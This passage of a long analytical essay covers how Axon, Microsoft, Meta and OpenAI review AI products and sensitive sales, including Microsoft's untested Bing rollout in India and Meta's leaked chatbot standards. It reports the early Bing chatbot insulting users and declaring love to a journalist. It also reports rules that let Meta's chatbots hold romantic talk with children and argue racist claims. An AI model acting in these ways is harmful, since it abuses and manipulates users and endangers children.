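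In April 2026 CBC News obtained documents naming the Israeli company Corsight AI as the software's supplier, which Axon had refused to identify. The documents also raised privacy concerns, including wording that could allow sensitive data to be shared, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026). McLeod was still reviewing the project more than three months after the trial was due to end. Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026) quotes Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto lab, calling the project probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she had seen in Canada.

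Axon has meanwhile been seeking more body-camera business in Canada. It won a Toronto contract without competition in late 2025 and has lobbied the federal government and several provinces, according to *U.S.-based companies lobby police departments across Canada about body cameras* (Azizi Kashi, 2026). If Axon decides face recognition is ready to sell, Canadian police forces will be obvious customers.

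## Microsoft: review of sensitive uses and the limits of its reach

Unlike Axon, which asked about a dozen outsiders for advice, Microsoft relies mainly on its own employees to review AI products and sales, as Google does. It publishes annual figures on their work. The reviewers have narrowed some products, and the company says it has turned down sales. But most reviews happen before a product ships, so the reviewers may learn little about how customers then use it. In 2025 journalists described how an Israeli intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud, a use the company's own inquiry had missed.

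### Aether and the Office of Responsible AI

Microsoft set up an ethics committee called Aether (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research) in 2017. Its members are researchers, engineers and lawyers from across the company, and according to Schuett and colleagues, it advises Microsoft's leaders. In its early years it had a working group on sensitive uses of AI.

In 2019 Microsoft added the Office of Responsible AI, a permanent staff led by the lawyer Natasha Crampton. The office writes the company's rules for AI and runs its reviews. Its main rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, also dates from 2019. Aether still exists, but the office now handles individual cases.

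A Responsible AI Council oversees the programme and meets every quarter. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, lead the council. The remaining members are vice-presidents from engineering, sales and other parts of the business. Responsible-AI leaders also brief a committee of the board of directors, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026).

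### From an employee's report to a decision

Microsoft calls a use of AI "sensitive" if people could foreseeably use or misuse the system in a way that meets any of three criteria:

- It could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, such as their access to health care.
- It could cause significant physical or psychological injury.
- It could restrict human rights, as cameras that analyse crowds in public places might.

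Employees must notify the Office of Responsible AI of any such use, according to Microsoft's submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. A review then goes roughly as follows:

1. The team building the product, or a custom system for one customer, reports it to the office. Most divisions have "responsible AI champions" who help colleagues recognise a sensitive use.
2. The office's Sensitive Uses team works with the developers to identify what could go wrong. It may ask Microsoft's AI Red Team, whose job is to attack the company's own systems, to test the product.
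3. In complex cases the team consults the Sensitive Uses Panel, which brings in specialists in human rights, privacy, security and social science from elsewhere in the company.
4. The team issues requirements, which often go beyond the Responsible AI Standard. The developers have to meet them before release.
5. Senior executives settle the hardest cases. Microsoft has described its senior leadership team, headed by the chief executive, Satya Nadella, as the final decision-maker on the most sensitive and novel ones.

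The executives can therefore overrule the reviewers in either direction. Microsoft's reviewers lack the protection that the Common Rule gives a university's review board, and the company has not explained what happens when a powerful product group rejects their requirements.

Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes a typical case, the review of Smart Impression, which drafts the summary at the end of a radiologist's report. The reviewers and developers worried that a draft might include something the radiologist had not found, or omit a finding's location in the body. The reviewers issued requirements, and the developers kept the feature off until a radiologist chose to use it. They also blocked drafts from a patient's record until the radiologist had checked and signed them.

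More than 100 radiologists then tried the tool on 40,000 reports. By the end of a later public trial, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three-quarters with at most minor edits. These figures show that the tool was useful, but they do not measure its accuracy, since a tired radiologist may sign a draft that contains a mistake. Requiring a doctor to check every draft is sensible, but it works only if doctors read the drafts.

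### What the case numbers leave out

The Sensitive Uses team received more than 450 cases from July 2025 to June 2026, out of more than 1,900 since 2019. Over 30% involved AI agents or similar systems that act with some independence. Nearly 30% involved custom systems, most often for customers in health care and the life sciences.

Microsoft also reviews generative AI products that may not meet any of the three criteria. Employees submitted nearly 2,500 of these cases in the same twelve months, compared with more than 1,300 in all of 2024. To handle the volume, Microsoft now has employees answer a few factual questions about their product, and software assigns the requirements that apply.

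This is a reasonable way to save experts' time for risky products, but the answers come from the team that wants to launch the product. Microsoft says it has added quality checks on the answers, but doesn't say what share it checks or how often it finds mistakes.

Microsoft also does not publish the most useful numbers: how many products or sales its reviewers have refused, how many they have delayed, and how often executives have overruled them. It breaks down some cases by industry but gives no figure for police forces, armies or intelligence agencies. The sensitive-use cases it describes at length, including Smart Impression and a voice feature for its Copilot assistant, all ended in a release.

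Outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft's review is careful or lenient from the number of cases it receives. Microsoft could publish the number of refusals without naming customers, though a low number would not prove that the review is weak, since university review boards also seldom reject studies.

### Sales that Microsoft says it refused

In April 2018 Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher who helped to lead Aether, told a conference at Carnegie Mellon University that "significant sales have been cut off" because of the committee's advice. In other cases, he said, Microsoft had written limits into the contract, such as a ban on using its software for face recognition. This would be strong evidence that the committee constrained the company, because someone at Microsoft wants each sale to go through. However, the only evidence is the company's own account, and Horvitz named no customers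 and gave no amounts.

A year later Smith gave more detail about another refusal. A California law enforcement agency had wanted face recognition in officers' cars and body cameras so that they could check everyone they stopped against a database of suspects. Smith said developers had trained the software mostly on pictures of white men, so officers would wrongly hold women and people from minorities for questioning more often. Axon's board reached a similar conclusion two months later.

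Smith also said Microsoft had refused to put face recognition on cameras across the capital of a country that the campaign group Freedom House rates as "not free". It had agreed to supply a prison in the United States because it thought the limited setting made the technology acceptable. This suggests the company judged each case on its facts, but Smith did not name the agency, the country or the prison. In 2023 Microsoft again said it had declined to build and deploy particular AI applications. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports this as the company's claim.

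These accounts warrant some caution. In June 2020 the American Civil Liberties Union published emails from 2017 and 2018 in which Microsoft staff tried to interest the US Drug Enforcement Administration in face recognition. This sales effort overlapped with the period when Aether was reportedly stopping deals. The reported refusals may still have happened, but executives chose which cases to describe and left this one out.

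### Products that Microsoft narrowed

Outsiders can check two other decisions, because customers lost features or had to accept new terms.

In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire tools meant to infer people's emotions, gender and age from their faces. New customers were barred from using them immediately, and existing customers had until the end of June 2023. Crampton wrote that experts disagreed about the definition of "emotions" and about whether software could recognise them across different regions and groups of people. Unlike Google, Microsoft withdrew a working feature from existing customers, though it kept the technology in Seeing AI, an app that describes the world to people with poor sight.

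The second decision concerns the voice-copying product that Microsoft's reviewers cleared in 2021. Customers must now apply for access, Microsoft may have to approve each use in advance, and nobody may use the product to impersonate a politician in a misleading way. Similar restrictions apply to face recognition. The rules are public, but only Microsoft knows how many applicants it rejects and how well it enforces the terms.

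Reviewers contributed to both decisions, which cost Microsoft some business, but they may not have had to overcome much resistance. Emotion recognition was a minor feature with a weak scientific basis, and a scandal over a fake voice could have cost the company more than the product earned.

### The end of the Ethics and Society team

Microsoft also had a responsible-AI team called Ethics and Society, whose designers, engineers and philosophers helped product teams apply the company's principles. Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in the newsletter *Platformer* in March 2023 that the team had about 30 members at its largest, in 2020. Microsoft moved most of them to other groups in October 2022, leaving about seven. It eliminated the rest in March 2023 as part of 10,000 job cuts.

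*Platformer* obtained a recording of the October meeting. In it, John Montgomery, a vice-president for AI, told the team that Scott and Nadella were putting very strong pressure on staff to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. An employee asked him to reconsider, and he declined because the pressure had not changed. Scott also co-led the Responsible AI Council, so he oversaw both the launches and the people who might slow them down.

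Microsoft replied that responsible-AI work had grown elsewhere in the company. It said it had spent six years adding people to product teams and to the Office of Responsible AI. In May 2023, Crampton said that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. Microsoft counted more than 400 by the end of that year. By these figures, the loss of seven people was small, and the office that ran the reviews remained in place.

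However, the team had done a different job from the office, working with designers on problems that no written rule yet covered. For example, it wrote a memo warning that Bing Image Creator, which generates pictures, could harm artists' livelihoods by copying their style. The team suggested blocking the names of living artists. Employees told *Platformer* that Microsoft began testing the tool in several countries without blocking the names. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch in response to the memo. The team could only advise, and it was soon disbanded.

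### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and later built its products on OpenAI's models. The two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful new models for serious risks before release. The board was unusual because its reviewers came from both companies and neither could easily dissolve it alone. It was also supposed to approve models before the public used them, a much stronger power than Aether had.

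In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in late 2022 without the board's approval. He said the test used an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. According to Kokotajlo, board members learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and they did nothing to stop a wider release.

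Microsoft first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. It later confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. It also confirmed that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, but said the board had approved them afterwards.

OpenAI's board of directors did not hear about the breach promptly either. According to Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal*, an OpenAI employee stopped a director in a corridor after a long board meeting and asked whether the board knew about it. Hagey also reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told the directors that the joint board had approved three new features of GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one of them.

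It is not publicly known why Microsoft did not ask first. Its staff may have thought that a small test did not count as a deployment. But the people in India who used Bing were members of the public, and at least one complained on Microsoft's support site in November 2022 about a rude and erratic chatbot. When Microsoft opened the new Bing to a much larger audience in February 2023, the chatbot insulted some users and told Roose that it loved him. Microsoft responded by limiting conversation length. A review before the Indian test, or a careful look at its results, might have led the company to set that limit earlier.

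The Deployment Safety Board had the right to refuse approval, but it depended on the companies to tell it when approval was needed. A board that approves a test after it has ended cannot protect the people who took part. OpenAI has since created its own safety committee, which can stop a release.

### Unit 8200 and the first inquiry

Microsoft's own staff ran the test in India. The company's hardest case concerned a customer, Israel's Ministry of Defense, and the data that one of the ministry's intelligence units stored on Microsoft's computers.

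During the war in Gaza, employees and journalists accused Microsoft of helping the Israeli military harm civilians. The company reviewed the claims internally and hired an outside firm to look for further facts. They interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. Microsoft (2025) announced in May that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud or AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defense ministry had broken its terms of service. Fortune pointed out that Microsoft did not name the outside firm or publish its report.

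Microsoft disclosed two limits to this inquiry. It could not see how customers used its software on their own machines or what the ministry did on clouds run by other companies.

Microsoft changed its position because of evidence published on 6 August 2025 in a joint investigation by the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call. The reporters drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources in the company and in Israeli intelligence. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for the military, had stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Three intelligence sources said officers had used the material to plan air strikes in Gaza. Others said it had prevented attacks and saved Israeli lives.

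The documents showed 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though the reporters could not tell how much belonged to Unit 8200. The documents also showed that Microsoft expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.

Nine days later Microsoft opened a second inquiry and gave it to the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September Brad Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled specific storage and AI services for the unit. Davies and Abraham (2025) reported in *Israel/OPT* that Microsoft had told Israeli officials Unit 8200 had violated its terms of service, which forbid mass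 surveillance of civilians.

### Why the company needed outside evidence

Smith said that Microsoft does not read its customers' data. He thanked the Guardian and said its sources had information that the company "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". This is generally a good rule, because hospitals, banks and newspapers also store files on Azure, and few would want Microsoft to open them whenever someone made an accusation.

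But privacy explains only part of the failure. The second inquiry did not open the ministry's files either. Covington and Microsoft identified the storage and the AI services from the company's own business records, such as financial statements, emails and internal messages, and some of those records presumably existed when the first inquiry began. The two blind spots that Microsoft had disclosed in May do not explain the failure, since the data was on Microsoft's own cloud.

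The journalists may have helped most by telling the investigators where to look. The first inquiry looked broadly at whether anyone had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza. For the second, the investigators had the name of a unit, the type of data and the country where the servers were. A large storage bill from an army may not seem odd to someone who doesn't already know that the army is recording phone calls.

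It is also possible that some employees knew but the information did not reach the reviewers. The leaked documents described daily contact between Microsoft's engineers and the unit. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that the unit had mentioned audio files and a lack of server space, and that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". Nadella attended part of a meeting with the unit's commander in 2021. Microsoft replied that he was there for ten minutes, that the relationship was about cybersecurity, and that the company had never known about the surveillance.

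In May 2026 the head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, stepped down, and several managers from its governance division reportedly left too. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) cites a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes that Microsoft had investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. If the subsidiary was not, even a well-run office in the United States would have reviewed an incomplete description.

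Microsoft has not said whether the Sensitive Uses team ever looked at the project. Phone surveillance of a whole population clearly fits the human rights criterion. But the criteria apply to AI systems, and a sales team might describe the project as secure storage with a translation service. The review also happens mainly before deployment, but the unit planned to increase its data tenfold over several years. A yearly review of military customers, like the one IRBs give risky studies, would have given Microsoft several chances to ask about the growth.

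### What changed after the cut-off

Switching off the services was a real constraint, since Microsoft gave up business with an important customer, but the review system does not deserve the credit. Journalists found the evidence, and executives acted seven weeks later, under pressure from protesting employees and from 60 investors who had asked in July for better checks on misuse. By then the unit had reportedly been storing calls on Azure for about three years.

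The effect on Palestinians is uncertain. The ministry apparently planned to move the data to a competing cloud, and sources told the Guardian that the unit had chosen Amazon's. Microsoft's refusal may therefore have changed little except where the recordings were stored. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the ministry, including licences for office software, and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

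In December 2025, Microsoft shareholders rejected a proposal to assess the company's human rights checks, according to *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (Nagraj, 2026). In May 2026, EFF and four other rights groups asked Microsoft to publish the findings of its investigation and suspend business tied to serious abuses.

Microsoft answered the first request in June 2026 with a short document, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. In it, the company confirmed that the findings had not changed since September. It also announced stricter checks before national security contracts and further reviews when a conflict breaks out or a project grows, and promised clearer guidance on when staff should pass a concern to experts. The summary does not mention the departures in Israel or explain why the first inquiry failed.

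Microsoft also plans to change how it oversees employees with security clearances from foreign governments, a measure that the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* highlights. Such an employee may know what a customer is doing but be forbidden by law to tell headquarters. Better guidance can help in doubtful cases, but a company cannot release its staff from another country's secrecy laws.

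Employees can now use an internal website to report concerns about how Microsoft develops or sells its technology, anonymously if they wish. If employees trust the website, it could bring in the kind of information the first inquiry lacked. Microsoft promises not to retaliate, but it had already dismissed several employees in August 2025 after they protested on its premises, and some of their colleagues may still prefer to talk to reporters.

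Globes reports that the ministry wants to renew its contract with Microsoft at the end of 2026, on a smaller scale. The renewal will have to go through the new checks. Microsoft could show that these checks work by publishing the conditions it sets, or at least by confirming that someone outside the sales team had the power to reject the renewal.

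## Meta: research review, risk review and the Oversight Board

Meta, called Facebook until 2021, internally reviews its new products and its research on users. It also funds an outside Oversight Board that can overrule it on individual posts, a power the outside advisers at DeepMind, Google and Axon never had. But the Board does not approve products. In 2025 a leak showed that several of Meta's internal departments had approved rules allowing its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children.

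### The experiment on users' emotions

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed, the main list of posts from friends. Adam Kramer, a Facebook researcher, wanted to know whether emotions spread between people online. He published the results in the journal PNAS in June 2014 with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who had worked on the study at Cornell University. A month later the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, published *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, which questioned how Facebook had treated the participants.

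Facebook hid some posts containing positive words from one group of users and some posts containing negative words from another. Each time a user opened the feed, each post of the relevant kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden. Users could still find the hidden posts on their friends' pages. Two comparison groups had a similar share of posts hidden at random, so the researchers could separate the effect of emotional content from the effect of seeing fewer posts.

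When Facebook hid positive posts, users wrote about ten fewer positive words and four more negative words per 10,000. When it hid negative posts, they wrote seven fewer negative words and six more positive words per 10,000. The largest of these effects was only about one-fiftieth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much users normally differ from one another. The researchers argued that such small effects still matter on a service of Facebook's size, where they could change hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

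The study counted words, so it cannot show whether anyone felt worse. Someone whose friends seem gloomy may decide not to post about a holiday. Serious harm was probably rare, but some of the nearly 700,000 people in the study must have been depressed, and Facebook did not ask any of the participants for permission. The paper treated their acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Forbes later reported that Facebook had added the word "research" to that policy four months after the experiment.

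### Why Cornell did not review the experiment

Cornell's institutional review board decided that it did not need to review the study because it concluded that Hancock was not directly engaged in research on people. Facebook had run the experiment itself, and Hancock had seen only the results, not users' data. The Common Rule did not bind Facebook because it was a private company paying for its own study.

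The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study’s Authorship and Review* (2014) compares statements from those involved, which do not fit together well. The Facebook paper credited Hancock and Guillory with helping to design the research, but Cornell described their early involvement only as "initial discussions". The board's decision may still have been correct, because the federal rule is mainly concerned with who deals with participants or handles their identifiable data. But the decision allowed two university researchers to help plan an experiment on people without any university board considering the risks.

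Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for the journal, told reporters that she had been concerned about the ethics but understood from the authors that their university's board had approved the study. She decided that the journal should not second-guess that approval. In fact, the board had only decided that the study was outside its responsibility.

Verma did not retract the paper, and noted that the Common Rule did not prevent it from using Facebook's data. But he was concerned that Facebook's methods might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out.

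### The research review Facebook built

In October 2014 Facebook announced an "enhanced review process" for research on particular groups of people or deeply personal subjects, along with a panel of employees to examine proposals. Fortune (2014) noted that the company gave no details of the enhanced review and did not say whether outsiders would take part.

Meyer (2014), in *Facebook Announces New Research Policies*, welcomed Facebook's promise to keep publishing research but thought nobody could judge the panel without knowing who sat on it and how it worked. She asked whether its members were trained in research ethics and whether researchers could appeal an arbitrary refusal. A suggestion that Facebook would run fewer experiments alarmed her most, since experiments are the best way to find out what a product does to people.

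Facebook answered some of these questions two years later. *Research review at Facebook* (Jackman, 2016) described a process that Jackman and her colleague Lauri Kanerva also set out in a law journal. Kanerva, who ran the process, had managed review boards at Stanford University.

New researchers first attended a course on the review process. Before starting a study, they had to propose it to a research lead, an expert in their field with training in research ethics. The lead could quickly approve routine work, such as testing the colour of a button. A panel of five reviewed studies of sensitive subjects or of particular groups, such as people of a certain age. The panel weighed the benefits against the risks and could consult outside experts. These studies could begin only when all five members agreed.

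| | Facebook's review in 2016 | IRB under the Common Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Routine studies | A research lead approves them | Some are exempt; one experienced member can review others |
| Full review | Five Facebook employees | At least five members, one with no other tie to the institution |
| Vote needed to approve | Unanimous | Majority of members present |
| Participants' consent | Not among the criteria Jackman lists | Required unless the board waives it under set conditions |
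| Outside checks | None required by the Common Rule | Federal inspectors can read the minutes and demand corrections |

Facebook's research review group required a unanimous vote, which made it stricter on paper than a university board, but outsiders could not tell how often any member stopped a study. Facebook also declined to name the group's five members, according to the Benton Institute's *Facebook Offers Details on How It Handles Research* (2016).

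Under these rules the 2012 experiment would probably have gone to the full group, because it concerned people's emotions. The members might have excluded teenagers, required Facebook to tell participants afterwards, or approved the experiment unchanged. ETCentric's *Facebook Reveals More on Ethical Regulation of its Research* mentions one criterion that Kramer's experiment might not have met, which was whether a study matched how consumers expected Facebook to use their information.

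The main weakness was that research leads decided which proposals the group would see, though they had relevant training and, Jackman wrote, tended to send too many proposals rather than too few. The process also covered only research, a loophole that consumer review boards would also have had. Facebook could avoid the group by changing the News Feed for everyone without a study.

### The end of two responsible-AI teams

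Meta's Responsible Innovation team advised product teams. It had more than 20 members, including ethicists, and advised Facebook Dating against letting people filter potential partners by race, according to PC Gamer. Meta disbanded the team in September 2022, while cutting costs after its profits and share price fell, Fortune (2022) reported.

A separate Responsible AI team lasted another year. It published more than 20 "system cards", public explanations of how AI chooses what people see on Facebook and Instagram. According to Benzinga's summary of a Business Insider article, the team faced competing interests within Meta and had to compete for resources. Some insiders thought the cards had taken too long. The team had also shifted towards work to satisfy regulations. Jérôme Pesenti, formerly Meta's head of AI, thought this shift was reasonable but said not everyone had welcomed it.

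In November 2023, Meta split up the team. Most members moved to the group building generative AI, and some moved to AI infrastructure. A spokesperson told Reuters (2023) that Meta wanted to bring the members closer to the development of its main products, and that they would keep supporting responsible AI work across the company.

Pichai gave almost the same reason when he moved Google's responsible-AI staff five months later, and Meta's move had a similar drawback. Former members of the team now reported to managers whose main job was to ship generative AI, and they no longer had their own director who could take a disagreement to senior executives. Meta did not announce any new right for them to delay a product.

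### Automating product risk reviews

Meta also had reviewers who had to approve new features before release. They considered whether a feature might violate privacy, harm minors or spread misleading or toxic content. The privacy reviews resulted from Meta's 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

*Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) describes, from internal documents, a new system that would automate up to 90% of these risk assessments. Under the plan, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team can launch once it confirms that it has met the requirements.

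People would still review some projects, including ones that involved new risks, but human review would no longer be automatic, and the product team would usually decide whether to ask for it. Decisions about products and data in the European Union would stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland, so European users might notice less of a change.

Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. But the documents showed that it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods.

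Zvika Krieger, who directed the Responsible Innovation team until 2022, said that most engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. He said earlier self-assessments had sometimes become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. A former executive feared that Meta would release more products with less opposition and discover the harm afterwards. A current employee close to the reviews called the change "fairly irresponsible".

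Katie Harbath, who spent ten years in Facebook's public policy department, was more favourable to automation. She thought it could reduce duplicated work, and that a company wanting both speed and quality would need more AI because people can do only so much. She also wanted people to check the system.

Nine in ten changes at Meta may really be minor, and a tired reviewer working through thousands of them may do worse than software, so the 90% figure alone does not show that the plan was reckless. The more serious problem is that the product team supplies the answers, as with Microsoft's questionnaire. In 2016 a trained research lead decided which of Facebook's studies needed a closer look, but under the 2025 plan that decision usually belonged to the product team, which had a launch date to meet.

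In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its privacy and risk teams, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. Michel Protti, the executive responsible for product privacy and compliance, told staff that Meta had moved from individual manual reviews to a more consistent, automated process. He explained that technology could now handle routine work, according to *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025).

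The plan has since become Meta's official policy. Meta's post *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026) announced in March a company-wide programme, "with AI at its core", to replace the old privacy review. PYMNTS's *Meta Deploys AI to Accelerate and Enhance Risk Review During Product Development* reports that the AI pre-fills documents and identifies the requirements that apply to a product. Digital Watch's *New AI system improves product safety checks at Meta* adds that the AI looks for problems before testing begins, while human experts concentrate on complex or high-impact cases.

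Meta says the programme finds risks earlier and produces "dramatically better outcomes". This may be true, since software can check a product every day, while a committee may review it only once. Meta could support the claim by publishing its audits, especially the share of automated approvals that human reviewers would have refused.

### Chatbot rules that passed review

On 14 August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters revealed an internal Meta document, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*. It ran to more than 200 pages and defined which chatbot answers Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products. Meta confirmed the document's authenticity.

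The standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They also allowed it to comment on a child's attractiveness, though not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Other passages allowed a chatbot to argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, or to invent damaging claims about a living person as long as it said the claims were untrue.

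According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. These reviewers had the rule in writing, whereas reviewers involved in other companies' failures often lacked information. For example, Microsoft's first inquiry did not find out what Unit 8200 was storing, and Axon's board never assessed drones in schools.

Meta spokesperson Andy Stone called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, which he said prohibited content that sexualises children. He admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta removed the passages about romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them.

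A rule that distinguishes children under 13 from older ones looks like the work of somebody who had thought about where the limit should be. It is still possible that nobody read the whole document carefully, though that explanation does not fit the passages very well. In a text of that length, a lawyer may look for legal liability and an engineer for rules that a model can learn, and each may assume that the ethicist has considered the children.

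Commercial pressure may have been more important. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta, pushed by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had loosened its chatbots' restrictions to make them more engaging, and that employees in several departments had raised concerns. Meta disputed that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards. If the newspaper's account is right, the reviewers were approving standards for a product that the chief executive wanted to be less restricted.

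Outside reviewers would probably have noticed the problem. Republican senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation the day after the Reuters story, and people in both parties condemned the rules. A panel that had one child psychologist or parents' representative, and was free to publish its objections, might have stopped the rules before any chatbot used them.

Meta said in late August that it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and to avoid discussing suicide, self-harm and eating disorders with them. In January 2026 it announced it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, complained that Meta had changed its chatbot rules only after several news outlets reported sexual conversations with minors.

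The case also shows a limit of automated risk review. Software can check thousands of products against a company's standards more consistently than people can, but if those standards permit a chatbot to flirt with a child, the software may consistently approve it.

### How the Oversight Board works

Meta created the Oversight Board to hear appeals against its decisions to remove posts or leave them up. The Board published its first rulings in January 2021. Schuett and colleagues described it in 2023 as the only ethics board in practice that could make binding decisions.

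Meta pays for the Board through a trust, which funds a separate company that runs it. Members have contracts with that company rather than with Meta. They work part-time for a reported six-figure salary and serve three-year terms, renewable twice. A committee of members proposes new ones. The trustees may remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but the Board's charter forbids removing one because of a ruling.

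Members are therefore much better protected from Meta than Google's reviewers or Axon's advisers were from their companies. They are not completely independent, because Meta appoints the trustees and funds the trust. Meta could also decline to renew that funding, though it would have to do so publicly.

A user who has lost an appeal within Meta can take the case to the Board, and Meta can refer cases itself. A committee of Board members selects a small number that raise important questions. The Board then decides whether the post should stay up, and Meta must comply unless doing so would break the law. The Board may also recommend changes to Meta's rules, which Meta must respond to publicly but can reject.

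In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the Oversight Board reviewed a deepfake video of a local politician speaking, which Meta had left on Facebook. The Board found that the video contained hate speech against refugees and overturned Meta's decision. The ruling directly constrained Meta, though a ruling may come months after a video appears, when most of its audience has already seen it.

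The Board's best-known case shows that a binding ruling can still leave most of the decision to Meta. Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. In May the Board upheld the suspension but objected that it had no end date, and gave Meta six months to choose a penalty that followed clear rules. Meta chose a two-year suspension and wrote new rules for public figures during unrest.

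### The moderation changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and instead have users write "community notes" to correct misleading posts. Meta also loosened its rules on hate speech, including those on insults about sexual orientation and gender identity, and set its automated systems to look mainly for the most serious violations. Meta did not need the Board's consent for these decisions, although they affected far more posts than the Board could ever review.

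The Board at first welcomed a new approach to fact-checking, but by April it was more critical. In a group of rulings, it wrote that Meta had made the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and had not told the public whether it had first examined the risks to human rights. The Board asked Meta to assess the effects and report on its progress every six months.

The same group of rulings covered three posts supporting the anti-immigrant riots in Britain in summer 2024. The Board overturned Meta's original decisions to leave them up. These rulings were binding, but they did not require Meta to restore fact-checking or its earlier hate speech rules.

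Zuckerberg's defenders could say this division of power is right. Fact-checkers make mistakes, people disagree strongly about what counts as hate speech, and the board's members, about 20 part-timers whom no users elected, have a weak claim to write the rules for billions of people. But users didn't elect Zuckerberg either, and the directors cannot easily overrule him because he controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes.

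### The Board in 2026

The Board was still operating in late 2026 and had begun to look beyond individual posts. In June it raised "due process concerns" about how Meta bans accounts, according to *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (Bell, 2026). A ban can matter much more to a user than losing one post, because it removes everything they have published and cuts them off from their followers.

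On 20 October the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) issued a statement about Meta's handling of elections. Meta had wrongly acted against an Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement opposed to President Trump. During Brazil's presidential campaign it had also used its fraud rules against advertising accounts linked to President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. Combs (2026) reports in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* that Meta blamed technical glitches, while critics complained of suppression.

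The Board thought Meta's existing safeguards should have caught the No Kings error. It asked why the accounts were not in Cross-Check, a programme that gives prominent users an extra human review before Meta acts against them. It also thought staff should have passed the Brazilian case to specialists, according to IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026). A technical fault can affect a campaign within hours, long before an appeal can reach the Board. To prevent this, Meta would have to build better safeguards into its systems, which the Board can only advise it to do.

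## OpenAI: advisers and safety teams without a veto

Meta's Oversight Board can at least order the company to restore a post, but OpenAI gave no such power to the council of mental health experts it set up in October 2025. Three months later, every member opposed a plan to let adults have sexual conversations with ChatGPT, and OpenAI told them it would go ahead anyway. It later shelved the plan, apparently mainly for reasons other than their advice. Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI also dissolved or reorganised four of its own teams that studied the dangers of AI.

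### The Expert Council on Well-Being and AI

OpenAI announced the council on 14 October 2025. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had taken his own life that April, were already suing the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* names eight members:

- David Bickham, who studies how social media affects young people
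- Mathilde Cerioli, a neuroscientist who works on AI and child development
- Munmun De Choudhury, a computer scientist who studies technology and mental health
- Tracy Dennis-Tiwary, a psychologist who also designs mental health games
- Sara Johansen, founder of Stanford's digital mental health clinic
- David Mohr, who studies digital treatments for depression and anxiety
- Andrew Przybylski, an Oxford professor of human behaviour and technology
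- Robert Ross, a former paediatrician who ran a large health foundation

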